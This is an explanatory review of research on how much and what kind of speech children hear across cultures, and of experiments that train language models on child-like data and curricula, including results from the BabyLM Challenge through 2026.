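Most of these findings come from North America and Europe. In a Yucatec Mayan village in Mexico, children of 13 months heard 55 utterances an hour addressed to them, while children of about the same age in Chicago heard 605. By around two and a half, the counts were 209 and 970. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) compares these figures with results from its own study of the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in lowland Bolivia. Observers visited six villages and noted every half hour what each person present was doing. From 43,903 observations, the researchers estimated that people spend less than one minute per daylight hour talking to a child under four.

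That estimate is probably low. The observers noted at most two activities per person, and Cristia and her colleagues did not count speech to a group as addressed to the child. Later daylong recordings gave a maximum of about 4.8 minutes an hour. The total depends even more on what counts as input. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, recorded 24 Tsimane children and found that including overlapping and background sound quadrupled the estimate of what they hear. Whether a corpus is "child-sized" depends on the same choice about what to count.

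*Children Learn Best From Their Peers* compares results from three other communities, with the warning that the methods were only approximately similar.

| Community | Speech to the child, minutes per hour | Other speech nearby, minutes per hour | Share addressed to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseltal Maya, Mexico | 3.6 | 21.1 | 15% |
| Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea | 3.1 | 35.9 | 8% |
| Shipibo-Konibo, Peru | 3.9 | 16.3 | 19% |

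Nearly half of the speech addressed to the Shipibo-Konibo children came from other children. *Input to the Language Learning Infant* reports that infants in both Peru and Switzerland paid more attention to overheard speech from children than from adults.

The Tseltal figures come from *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (Casillas, Brown and Levinson, 2020), which is based on an hour transcribed from each of ten daylong recordings of children up to the age of three. Mothers there carry young infants on their backs while they work. The children nevertheless babbled, spoke and combined words at about the ages usual in Western countries, and all five who were 14 months or older produced utterances of several words. The study covered only ten children and measured when each stage began, so it could have missed differences in vocabulary size or grammar. The children may also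 have learned more than the daily average suggests from busy stretches, when people spoke to them at a rate of 13 minutes an hour.

Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested whether Tseltal infants learn from talk between other people. Twenty-one infants aged 5 to 15 months, none yet walking, sat on their mothers' laps in front of two pictures. With her eyes closed, the mother repeated a sentence from her headphones that named one picture, and a camera recorded where the infant looked. Infants looked more at the named picture for all eight pairs of common nouns, and the effect was about as strong as in similar tests of American infants.

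They might still have learned those nouns from the little speech addressed to them. The second experiment avoided this problem by pairing photographs of faces with respectful greeting terms that Tseltal speakers never say to infants. Infants again looked more at the right face, but the evidence is weaker. The effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold when averaged by infant. It was significant in an analysis that included more trials, but that analysis counted looking time in 20-millisecond slices. Neighbouring slices are far from independent, so the result looks more certain than it is.

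In the United States, overheard speech seems to do little for children's vocabulary. Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald (2013) recorded 29 Spanish-learning toddlers from low-income families. Toddlers whom adults spoke to more had larger vocabularies, but the amount of talk between adults made no difference. Research on English learners has found similar results, and Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that no study has found that the amount of overheard speech predicts vocabulary growth. Even in the Yucatec village, the variety of words that people addressed to children at 24 months predicted vocabulary at 35 months. Foushee and Srinivasan suggest that children whose parents manage their attention learn to ignore other conversations, while children whom adults seldom address learn to listen in. Nobody has tested this directly.

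Hearing little direct speech may also have disadvantages that do not show up in the milestones. *Child-caregiver interaction in two remote Indigenous Australian communities* mentions suggestions that it is associated with relatively late language development. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* reports that Tsimane children and adults scored lower than people elsewhere at repeating made-up words, although the tests being compared were designed separately.

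Choosing a corpus therefore partly means choosing which culture to model. In the 2024 BabyLM corpus, half of the transcribed speech comes from conversations with young children, close to the Chicago proportion of about 60%. A corpus modelled on Rossel Island would consist almost entirely of conversations between other people, and would be just as developmentally plausible.

### What sight and company add

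Children can often see the things they hear people talk about. Hu and colleagues note that children learn nouns more easily than verbs and concrete nouns more easily than abstract ones, arguably because objects such as cups are easier to see than ideas. But the scene doesn't always make clear what a word refers to. A parent may mention the dog after it has left the room, or say *dog* when a ball and a sofa are also in view.

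Erin Campbell and colleagues (2024) compared 40 blind children with a large sample of sighted children and found that the blind children's vocabularies were about half a year behind on average but contained much the same kinds of words. The psychologist Elika Bergelson, quoted in DeSmith's *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, describes blind adults' language as "largely indistinguishable" from that of sighted people. Blind children can also learn words for seeing. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman (1985) described a blind girl who reached upwards with her hands when an experimenter asked her to look up. She had worked out that *look* means to explore, and Landau and Gleitman argued that the sentences in which people use a verb help a child learn its meaning.

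This is encouraging for a model that has only sentences, but the girl could also touch things, hear tones of voice and ask questions. She could do without sight because she had these other channels, and a text-only model has none of them.

Live company seems harder to replace than sight. Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003) had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American infants over 12 sessions. Afterwards the infants could distinguish two Mandarin sounds that other American infants confused. Infants who received the same material on video or as sound alone showed no measurable learning. Jacqueline Sachs, Barbara Bard and Marie Johnson (1981) studied Jim, a hearing boy of deaf parents, who had learned English mainly from television. At three years and nine months he knew many words but combined them oddly, and his grammar improved quickly once an adult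 began talking with him regularly. A single case is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the experiment.

Bazin and colleagues point out that a parent often gestures and attends to the same objects as the child while talking. A model, though, receives both a parent's words and a film's words as text, so children's trouble learning language from television is no reason to expect subtitles to teach a model badly.

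### A recipe, or a diet for children only

Researchers can interpret these findings in two ways. One is that children's input is worth copying when training language models. Parents rephrase a message while the child still has it in mind and correct errors moments after they occur, and their talk helps most when the child takes part in the conversation. Copying this input would mean keeping related sentences together and letting the model speak and get replies. Transcripts of child-directed speech provide only the related sentences, so this interpretation could still be right even if a model learned little from them.

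The other reading is that the input works only because a child receives it. Children learn to talk in talkative and quiet homes, and so do children carried on their mothers' backs in Tenejapa and blind children in the United States. They all have a human brain and live among people who use language. Feng and colleagues lean towards this reading. Their models did no better on child-directed speech than on other text, and the researchers attribute children's advantage mainly to how children learn. The contrast with reading may also support this view. Almost all children learn to talk, but according to Ambridge, most of the world's children did not have reading lessons until the 1960s. A language model starts with written text, which people need lessons to read.

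The cross-cultural evidence counts against the idea that children need a great deal of child-directed speech, but it does not show that such speech is useless. Marisa Casillas, who led the Tseltal study, rejects that inference in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*, and says that timing and context may also be crucial. Timing and context are hard to write into a corpus. Experimenters have mostly started with sentence length, repetition and the order of conversations, which are easy to manipulate.

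## Training experiments with child-like data and child-like order

Researchers were training neural networks in a child-like order decades before the BabyLM Challenge. The first results were dramatic, but others could not reproduce them. In modern experiments, gains from child-like order or child-like text also often shrink when the comparison model is better trained or the test covers different grammar.

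### Starting small

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children's limited memory helps them learn language. According to *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (2017), this "less is more" hypothesis began as an explanation of why children regularise inconsistent speech more than adults do. If people usually put one ending on a noun but sometimes, for no reason, use another, a learner who has trouble remembering the rarer ending will use the common one everywhere, and so follow a consistent rule. Experiments suggest that learners have more trouble retrieving the rare form than storing it.

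In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) tested whether a limited memory could also help a neural network learn grammar. The network read one word at a time and predicted the next. Its memory was a set of 70 numbers that it computed at each word and received as extra input with the next. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar in which verbs agreed with their subjects, some verbs needed an object, and nouns could take relative clauses. In *boy who boys chase chases boy*, for example, the network should predict the singular *chases* even though a plural noun and verb separate it from its subject, the first *boy*.

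When Elman trained the network on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences, it failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes matched a subject with a distant verb but got a neighbouring pair wrong, as in *the boys who the girl chase see the dog*. Elman then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences. The first phase had no relative clauses, and the share of sentences containing them rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, reaching 100% in the fifth. The network then learned the grammar and could handle new sentences.

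Elman considered this schedule unrealistic, because toddlers hear relative clauses too, and the language around them stays the same as they develop. A second experiment therefore gave the network the full language from the start but wiped its memory after every third or fourth word. The interval grew by a word in each of the next three phases, and in the last phase Elman stopped wiping the memory. The first phase took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the final result was as good.

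In Elman's explanation, training changes such a network's parameters in small steps and keeps no record of past examples, so the network cannot easily abandon a wrong solution. Sentences in the full language vary in word class, number, whether the verb takes an object, and how deeply clauses nest. Simple sentences vary only in the first three, and so do the short stretches that a network with a poor memory can use. A network that has learned these three is close to the right solution when it starts learning from harder sentences.

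The same property can make starting small harmful. Suppose a network should answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and the trainer at first leaves out the case where both are on. The network learns to answer "yes" if either switch is on, and usually cannot unlearn this when that case is added.

Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce the benefit of starting small in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997). They developed their case in a longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). The 1997 experiments used the same kind of network and almost the same grammar, but added restrictions of meaning. For instance, dogs could bark but not sing, only people could walk something else, and only dogs could be walked. Half of the networks trained throughout on a corpus in which 75% of the sentences had relative clauses. The other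 half worked up to that corpus through versions with none, 25% and 50%. Rohde and Plaut ran 20 networks in each condition on each of six versions of the grammar, 240 in all. The networks that started small did not do better on any version, and overall they did significantly worse.

Starting small did more harm when meaning limited which nouns a relative clause could modify. If only dogs bark, a clause containing *barks* shows that the noun before it was *dog*, which helps the network keep track of that noun until the main verb arrives. Such hints are common in ordinary language. Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn short-range links first on their own and then build on them, while early training on simple sentences creates representations that the network must later rebuild. They found a significant benefit from starting small in only one case, an artificial language in which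 every sentence had a relative clause and nothing in that clause, not even number, depended on the rest of the sentence.

Training settings probably account for part of the disagreement. Rohde and Plaut searched widely for good settings before they compared orders. Elman's network started with parameters very close to zero and changed them in larger steps. When Rohde and Plaut used settings similar to Elman's, starting with the full language still worked better, but the errors under both orders were more than twenty times larger than with their own settings. Elman's network may therefore have failed on the full language because of its settings, not because the language was too hard for it. That does not explain why starting with simple sentences helped Elman's network but not theirs. Their evidence also has gaps, because they averaged only the best 16 of every 20 networks and had only preliminary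 results on limited memory.

A transformer has exact access to every earlier word in its window, so researchers have to impose any memory limit on it. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) tested a limit that makes earlier words fade, with the results its title states. That limit stayed fixed throughout training, so the result is evidence that a poor memory helps language learning, but not that a growing one does. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tried a limit that relaxes. They penalised words in proportion to their distance from the current one and cut the penalty by 40% with each pass through the text, leaving about 1% of it after ten passes. This raised scores on broad grammar tests such as BLiMP but brought no consistent gain on the rare patterns that linguists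 cite as evidence for innate grammar.

### Sorting text from easy to hard

Curriculum learning means presenting training data in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have measured difficulty by sentence length, by how rare or varied the words are, by how deeply phrases are nested, and by surprisal, which is high when a model assigns the words low probability. Others ranked whole sources, starting with speech to children and ending with books or Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues find no consistent improvement from any of these measures. The next section gives the pooled results.

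All of these measures are substitutes for the order in which children hear language. Feng and colleagues could use the real order because the CHILDES transcripts record the child's age in each conversation. They split their 29 million words of transcripts into five blocks by age and trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on each block ten times before moving to the next. They did the same with TinyDialogues, conversations they had GPT-4 write around children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. They tested grammar with Zorro, which works like BLiMP but uses words common in speech to children, and on which guessing would score 50%.

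| Training text | Youngest first | Oldest first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 75.6% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| TinyDialogues | 78.2% | 77.7% | 79.5% |

Scores typically varied by one or two points between repeated runs, about as much as they differed between orders, so the experiment shows no benefit from following children's ages. The test is weak for CHILDES because about 90% of that text comes from conversations with children aged two to five, so the blocks cannot differ much. TinyDialogues covers a wider range of ages and also showed no benefit.

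The order of sentences within a conversation mattered slightly more. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the utterances inside each CHILDES conversation, GPT-2's Zorro score fell from 78.3% to 77.3%, and the score of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, fell from 58.4% to 56.0%. The models' word-similarity scores also matched people's judgements less closely. These drops are small, but any effect of conversation order is notable because Zorro tests single sentences.

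### Orders computed from a model

A sentence that is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, therefore used one model to order the training data for another. They trained the first model on the text in random order and saved a copy after each of ten passes. For each copy, they calculated the direction in which training on each document would move the parameters and compared it with the average direction for the whole corpus. Typical documents, whose direction was close to the average, scored high, and outliers scored low. They then trained a new model from scratch on the documents in order of score.

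The researchers tried 14 orders of the training data, including comparison orders, on three corpora of about 10 million words. They used a RoBERTa model and a Llama model, which predicts the next word like GPT-type models. On the 2024 BabyLM corpus, one influence-based order raised RoBERTa's average score across the tests from 46.6% to 55.3%. The same order raised Llama's score only from 54.1% to 55.4%, though another order raised it by 4.3 points.

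The results do not show that easy material should come first. Sorting documents from typical to unusual did no better overall than the reverse. A hand-made order of sources, from speech addressed to children up to books, raised RoBERTa's score by 11.8 points on the BabyLM corpus, but such orders did worse than the others overall. Trained in random order, RoBERTa scored 7.5 points below Llama on that corpus, and nearly every change of order improved its score. As with Elman's network, some of the gain may come from helping a model that was learning badly.

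Llama, which learned better in random order, lost 3.1 to 5.0 points under the worst orders, which moved through the corpus in blocks without returning to earlier ones. Schoenegger and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so individual gains are uncertain. Even a reliable gain would be weak evidence about how children learn, because the method depends on an earlier model that has already gone through all the text ten times.

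### One language first, or three together

Order has a clearer effect when the blocks of text are in different languages. In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models of about 110 million parameters on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in English, Dutch and Chinese, with one main language making up between 50% and 90% of the text. Staged training used only the main language first, then equal amounts of all three. Mixed training used the same text, shuffled, for the same number of passes. The two conditions loosely resemble learning a second language later and growing up with several.

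Mixed training scored higher than staged training in all 15 comparisons. The staged models fell furthest behind in the languages introduced late. With 80% English, the average Dutch score was 46.6 in mixed training and 40.8 in staged training, and the Chinese scores were 44.4 and 40.2. The long first stage seems to specialise the model in one language, and the second stage does not fully make up for it.

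Hwang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between mixtures mean little. Their best mixture, with 60% Dutch, beat an equal split by only 0.44 points. A win in all 15 comparisons is much harder to attribute to luck, although the runs share data and are not fully independent.

### Speech to children against Wikipedia

Much of the interest in speech to children as training text comes from BabyBERTa, a small RoBERTa-type model that Philip Huebner and colleagues trained in 2021 on 5 million tokens of American speech to children. It reached a level of grammar similar to that of a much larger RoBERTa trained on 30 billion tokens, according to *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025). When Huebner's group trained models on equal amounts of different text, those trained on speech to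 children scored higher on Zorro, a grammar test, than those trained on Wikipedia, and those trained on written text adapted for children scored higher still.

Later comparisons have given less consistent results. All scores below are percentages of sentence pairs a model judged correctly. CLAMS tests subject-verb agreement, and Yang and colleagues' PoSH-Bench tests four rare patterns explained later in this section.

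| Study | Words of each kind of text | Model | Test | Child-like text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 29 million | GPT-2 | Zorro | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | 29 million | RoBERTa | Zorro | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| Padovani and colleagues | 4.3 million | GPT-2 type | Zorro | 76 | 69 |
| Padovani and colleagues | 4.3 million | RoBERTa type | Zorro | 66 | 67 |
| Padovani and colleagues | 4.3 million | GPT-2 type | BLiMP | 61 | 61 |
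| Padovani and colleagues | 4.3 million | GPT-2 type | CLAMS, English | 60 | 71 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 million | GPT-2 type | PoSH-Bench | 60.3 | 50.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 million | GPT-2 type | PoSH-Bench | 74.7 | 66.1 |

The results depend partly on which grammar each test covers. About 40% of the English sentences in Padovani and colleagues' CHILDES corpus are questions, and that corpus's advantage came partly from test items about questions. On subject-verb agreement, models trained on Wikipedia did clearly better in all three languages tested. GPT-type models trained on Wikipedia scored 80% in French and 81% in German, compared with 64% and 69% for those trained on CHILDES.

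Test vocabulary could have biased these scores, since models do better on words that appear often in their training data. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new agreement tests using only nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora, from rare to very common. One version followed the word frequencies of CHILDES and the other those of Wikipedia. The models trained on Wikipedia scored higher on both. Even on the CHILDES version, they outscored the models trained on CHILDES by 72% to 63% in English, 86% to 78% in French and 83% to 73% in German.

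Repetition may hold back the models trained on speech to children. In English, sentences average about 6 words in CHILDES and 25 in Wikipedia, and about 28% of three-word sequences in CHILDES are distinct, compared with 68% in Wikipedia. A model can predict repetitive text partly by memorising phrases, but it has to find more general patterns to predict varied text. The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. Models whose answers depended more on word frequency were less accurate, but the correlation was only -0.34 and could be due to chance.

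The amount of text may matter too. Training on speech to children gave the GPT-type model a seven-point advantage on Zorro at 4.3 million words and none at 29 million. Lieke Gelderloos and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2020 for models trained on recorded speech. Speech to children may have helped early learning, but speech to adults led to better final results. Simple text might help a small model learn quickly at first and then offer it little new to learn, although nobody has tested this by training one model on steadily growing amounts of both simple and more complex text.

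Researchers also mean different things by child-like text. Padovani and colleagues used only what adults said to children, while Feng and colleagues used CHILDES with the children's own speech included. Yang and colleagues used corpora that mix transcribed conversation with subtitles, stories and simple encyclopedia articles. CHILDES makes up 40% of their 10-million-word version but only 9% of their 100-million-word version, so an advantage for the mixture doesn't show that speech to children helps on its own. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-2 scored higher on Zorro after training on the BabyLM mixture (82.9%) or on film and television subtitles (81.0%) than after training on CHILDES.

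In Feng and colleagues' experiment, however, RoBERTa scored 78.5% on Zorro after training on TinyDialogues and no more than 63% after training on any other text. The TinyDialogues conversations, which GPT-4 wrote, are cleaner and more varied than real transcripts. Feng and colleagues also trained on each of these conversations as a separate example but cut the other texts into fixed lengths, which may have contributed to the gap.

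Any advantage of child-directed language may come from speech in general. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) tested how well models learn verb meanings without the information that grammar provides. Models trained on speech between adults did about as well as models trained on speech to children, and both did better than models trained on written text. If that holds more widely, a trainer could use film subtitles or recorded interviews, which are far easier to collect than transcripts of family life.

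### Patterns that children rarely hear

Grammar tests such as BLiMP mostly cover patterns that appear in almost any text. The argument that children need innate grammar concerns patterns they hardly ever hear, and the standard example is the yes/no question. English speakers turn *the boy is happy* into *is the boy happy?* by moving *is* to the front. The rule could be "move the first *is*" or "move the *is* of the main clause". Both give the same result for short sentences, but they differ for *the boy who is smiling is happy*. The first rule produces *is the boy who smiling is happy?*, which children do not say. By one estimate, sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children.

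Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers on about 9.6 million words of child-directed speech from the CHILDES database, then tested whether the models formed questions using word order or clause structure. The models used word order. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen (2023) reported that models trained on simpler text learned clause-based rules for questions and passives from less data than models trained on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues attribute such disagreements largely to differences in the task, the training objective and the biases built into the models. For example, converting a statement into a question is a different task from assigning probabilities to two finished questions.

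PoSH-Bench takes the second approach and covers three more patterns besides questions. One is the ban on asking about certain parts of a sentence, as in *who did he trust Jack after seeing?* Linguists call the parts in question islands. Another is the rule that *himself* or *herself* must refer to someone in its own clause, so that *the boy said the girl likes himself* is wrong. The last is the limit on shortening *want to*. English allows *when do you wanna laugh?* but not *who do you wanna laugh?*

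Yang and colleagues also removed from some training corpora every sentence that directly shows the correct rule for these patterns. The table gives the accuracy of their GPT-type models.

| Pattern | Child-like text, 10 million words, direct examples removed | Child-like text, 100 million words | Wikipedia, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 51.9% | 60.4% |
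| *Himself* and *herself* | 52.8% | 73.1% | 60.7% |
| *Wanna* | 77.7% | 92.1% | 65.7% |
| Average | 63.6% | 74.7% | 66.1% |

Even without direct examples, the models did better than chance on all four patterns, though only slightly on questions and on *himself*, so they must have learned something from related sentences. Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference, so a shortage of these rare sentences, which linguists have argued about, does not seem to limit the models.

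The advantage of child-like text over Wikipedia comes largely from *wanna*, which appears in about one Wikipedia sentence in 9,000, so a model trained on Wikipedia has almost no chance to learn how people use it. Without that pattern, the difference ranges from 3.0 points in favour of Wikipedia to 2.6 in favour of child-like text, depending on the size of the corpus. On questions, Wikipedia is ahead by 4.6 to 8.5 points at all four sizes in Yang and colleagues' own scores, although they write that child-like text does better.

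Children soon outperform these models. In the studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children's accuracy on yes/no questions was 38% before about age four and a half and 80% from then until nearly six. On *himself* and *herself*, it rose from 57.5% soon after the fourth birthday to 89.4% at six. These numbers are only roughly comparable with the models' scores, because the children produced sentences or acted them out while the models compared probabilities. Still, the models were trained on up to 100 million words, more than a six-year-old has heard, and score near chance on questions. This performance is too weak to show that grammar can be learned without innate constraints, but it does not show that such constraints are necessary, because a different network might do better on the same text.

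Yang and colleagues tried giving the models information about structure. In one version, software analysed the grammar of every training sentence, and the model used the distances between words in that analysis to decide which words to attend to. This version did best of their modifications on BLiMP and two similar tests, and it helped with questions and with *himself*, but not with islands. A version that first trained on sequences of nested brackets and then had its memory limit gradually relaxed did better on islands, but no single modification improved all four patterns.

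### Runs of rephrased sentences

Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues (2024), in *BabyLM Challenge*, tested whether variation sets, the runs of rephrased sentences common in speech to children, help a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. An earlier pilot study had extracted natural variation sets from CHILDES and found no significant effect on BLiMP, possibly because software detects them unreliably. Haga and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, write variation sets from CHILDES sentences. They gave it a description and an example, and asked for words a ten-year-old would understand. From *What do you want?* it produced *What do you need?*, *Can you tell me what you want?* and three more.

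They started with 10 million words of speech to children, removed utterances of fewer than three words, and shuffled the rest to break up natural variation sets. They then built corpora in which artificial sets made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the text. In some runs, they joined the sentences of each set into one sequence, so that the model processed each version with the earlier ones in its context. In others, they put the sentences in successive batches, so that training updated the parameters after each version. As a control, they shuffled the sentences of every corpus, which kept the rephrasings but separated them. The table shows the average score on BLiMP, its supplement, EWoK and GLUE.

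| Presentation | Passes | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined, sets intact | 3 | 58.9 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Joined, shuffled | 3 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Successive batches, sets intact | 3 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| Successive batches, shuffled | 3 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 59.1 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| Joined, sets intact | 1 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
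| Joined, shuffled | 1 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| Successive batches, sets intact | 1 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| Successive batches, shuffled | 1 | 57.4 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.0 |

The 0% column shows roughly how much scores vary by chance. Those corpora contain no artificial sets, so "intact" and "shuffled" differ only in the random order of the sentences. Yet their averages differ by 0.4 points after three passes, and their GLUE scores by 0.7. Most of the other differences in the table are not much larger, and Haga and colleagues give no margins of error.

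The individual tests show two larger effects. When the sets were joined and intact, the BLiMP score after three passes fell from 60.8% with no variation sets to 57.8% with only variation sets. Haga and colleagues suggest that the artificial sets reduced the variety of words, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the same sentences scored 61.7% when shuffled. Joining the sentences must have lowered the score, plausibly because a model that has just read *What do you want?* can predict much of the next version by copying, and so gets less practice with grammar.

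The other effect is a higher score on GLUE, a test for which models get extra training on labelled examples. After one pass through the training text, the score with joined sets rose from 67.0% when the text had no variation sets to 70.2% when it had only variation sets. With shuffled sets it rose from 66.7% to 69.2%, so most of the gain came from having rephrasings in the text, not from presenting them in a row as a child hears them. Rephrasings could help with GLUE's task of judging whether two sentences mean the same, but the published scores average all its tasks. After three passes, the gain was 1.5 points with joined sets and zero with shuffled ones.

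Spreading each set over successive batches did not lower BLiMP scores but helped very little, raising them from 60.8% to 61.6% after three passes. EWoK could not show an effect in any condition because every score was within two points of chance (50%). Haga and colleagues had also expected variation sets to help more when the model read the text only once, as a child hears each sentence only once, but the results did not support this.

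Hu and colleagues, the organisers of the 2024 contest, gave the study an award and concluded that variation sets can improve scores, though it remains unclear how. It is hard to be more precise because every artificial set replaces other sentences, which makes the corpus less varied. The sets also consist of complete sentences, whereas fragments such as *To who?* make up about 30% of real speech to children. Haga and colleagues planned to compare rephrasings with the same number of exact repetitions, which would show whether a model gains anything from the changes in wording.

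## Four rounds of the BabyLM Challenge, and training with a teacher model

Each experiment on sentence order, speech to children or rephrasing compares a few models that one group trained. In the BabyLM Challenge, by contrast, many teams try their own ideas each year on the same tests and within the same word limits. Pooling their entries shows which kinds of idea tend to go with high scores. However, the teams choose their own methods and some are better at training models, so a pooled result is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

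### Winners from 2023 to 2025

| Year | Entries | Winner | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31 papers, 162 models | ELC-BERT (Strict and Strict-Small) | Architecture, with very long training |
| 2023 | | Contextualizer (Loose, which also allowed data other than text) | How the text is cut up and recombined |
| 2024 | 31 papers, 64 models | GPT-BERT (Strict and Strict-Small) | Training objective and choice of text |
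| 2025 | 12 papers, 32 models | Simple Diffusion (Strict, language tasks) | Training objective |
| 2025 | | CLASS-IT (Strict, human-likeness) | Further training on instructions and responses |
| 2025 | | AMLM-Hard-Decay (Strict-Small, language tasks) | Which words to hide |
| 2025 | | MoEP (Strict-Small, human-likeness) | Architecture |
| 2025 | | BLM (Interaction, both awards) | Feedback from a teacher model |

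ELC-BERT builds on LTG-BERT, an architecture that combines several published improvements to the transformer. In ELC-BERT, each layer also receives a mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights learned during training. Its creators' comparisons suggest that LTG-BERT accounted for much of the success. Repeated training on the same text probably also accounted for much of it, since the Strict-Small version went through its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, for a total of some 20 billion words.

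In the Strict track ELC-BERT averaged 74 out of 100, ahead of the organisers' best baseline (60) and Llama 2 (71), which had trained on trillions of words. Its lead over Llama 2 depends on a single test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set. In this test a model learns to sort sentences from examples that fit two rules at once. In one case every sentence labelled 1 contains both *the* and an adjective. The model then labels *A big dog barked* and *The dog barked*, which shows whether it learned the grammatical rule about adjectives or the surface rule about the word *the*. Scores run from −1, for a model that always follows the surface rule, to 1. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. The test made up 20% of the average, so it put ELC-BERT 4.2 points ahead of Llama 2, more than its overall lead.

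Contextualizer joined chunks of text from different places into new training samples, 40 times for each chunk. Warstadt and colleagues report that this worked better than 40 ordinary passes through the same text. Contextualizer also trained on one source at a time, in an order that changed at random on each pass, which the organisers counted as curriculum learning. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried some form of curriculum that year, and most found no consistent gain. One team tested a range of curricula with careful controls, found that none helped consistently, and won an award for a compelling negative result.

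GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, combines the two usual training objectives. Part of the time it predicts the next word from the preceding ones, as a GPT-type model does, for example *is* from *my dog*. The rest of the time it predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, but it gives each prediction one position early, where a GPT-type model would, so a single network can do both. Its training text came in equal parts from the official corpus, educational web pages, and textbook-like material written by another language model. It was therefore trained on more school material than speech to young children, although the school material covered general subjects and not English grammar.

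The organisers retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline for 2025, this time on the official corpus and with the new cap of ten passes. They tried three mixtures of the objectives and reported the results in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). When tested as next-word models, the version that spent 94% of its training on next-word prediction scored 60.2 on the language tasks, and the version with equal shares scored 60.1. A plain GPT-2 of similar size scored 55.4. Most of the difference between GPT-BERT and GPT-2 therefore seems to come from architecture and training settings rather than from mixing the objectives, unless a small share of hidden-word training provides most of the benefit.

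From 2025 the organisers gave separate awards for language tasks and for human-likeness, which includes how well a model's predictions match people's reading times. Neither Strict winner beat GPT-BERT. Simple Diffusion, which learns to restore text with varying numbers of words missing, scored 58.4 on language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. CLASS-IT scored 20.4 on human-likeness, against GPT-BERT's 26.5. With 10 million words, new models beat the baselines. AMLM-Hard-Decay, which hides the words it predicts worst, scored 58.3 on language tasks, against 57.3 for the best baseline. MoEP, whose network has specialised parts, scored 31.5 on human-likeness, against 19.8 for the best baseline. Much of MoEP's lead came from one test, which compares the order in which a model learns words with the order in which children learn them.

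### The 2026 leaderboard

The 2026 round ended with a workshop at the EMNLP conference in Budapest in late October. On 8 September, the top two models on the public Strict-Small leaderboard had 42.25 and 42.02 points, though leaderboard scores alone do not decide the awards. Both models came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that surveys the literature, designs experiments and runs them on its own. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked.

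Qiushi Engine's first model trained on compact restatements of the training text and used the words this saved for further material. The system then compared exact repetition with rewording, much as Haga's group had planned to do with variation sets. It found that they taught the model to use context in different ways, depending on the relation the model had to learn and how much text it saw at once. The second model drew on these results. If a passage describes someone moving a key from a drawer to a box, a model that only associates keys with drawers can predict many sentences without tracking the move. Qiushi Engine therefore hid more of the nearby clues so that the model had to look further back, while also training it to keep its earlier predictions on ordinary text.

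The best model from another team scored 41.80, and its name, "WWM curriculum", suggests that curricula are still competitive. The overall score is the average of nine tests, seven of language and two of human-likeness. Of the 0.45-point lead over this model, 0.31 points come from the human-likeness tests and 0.14 from the language tests.

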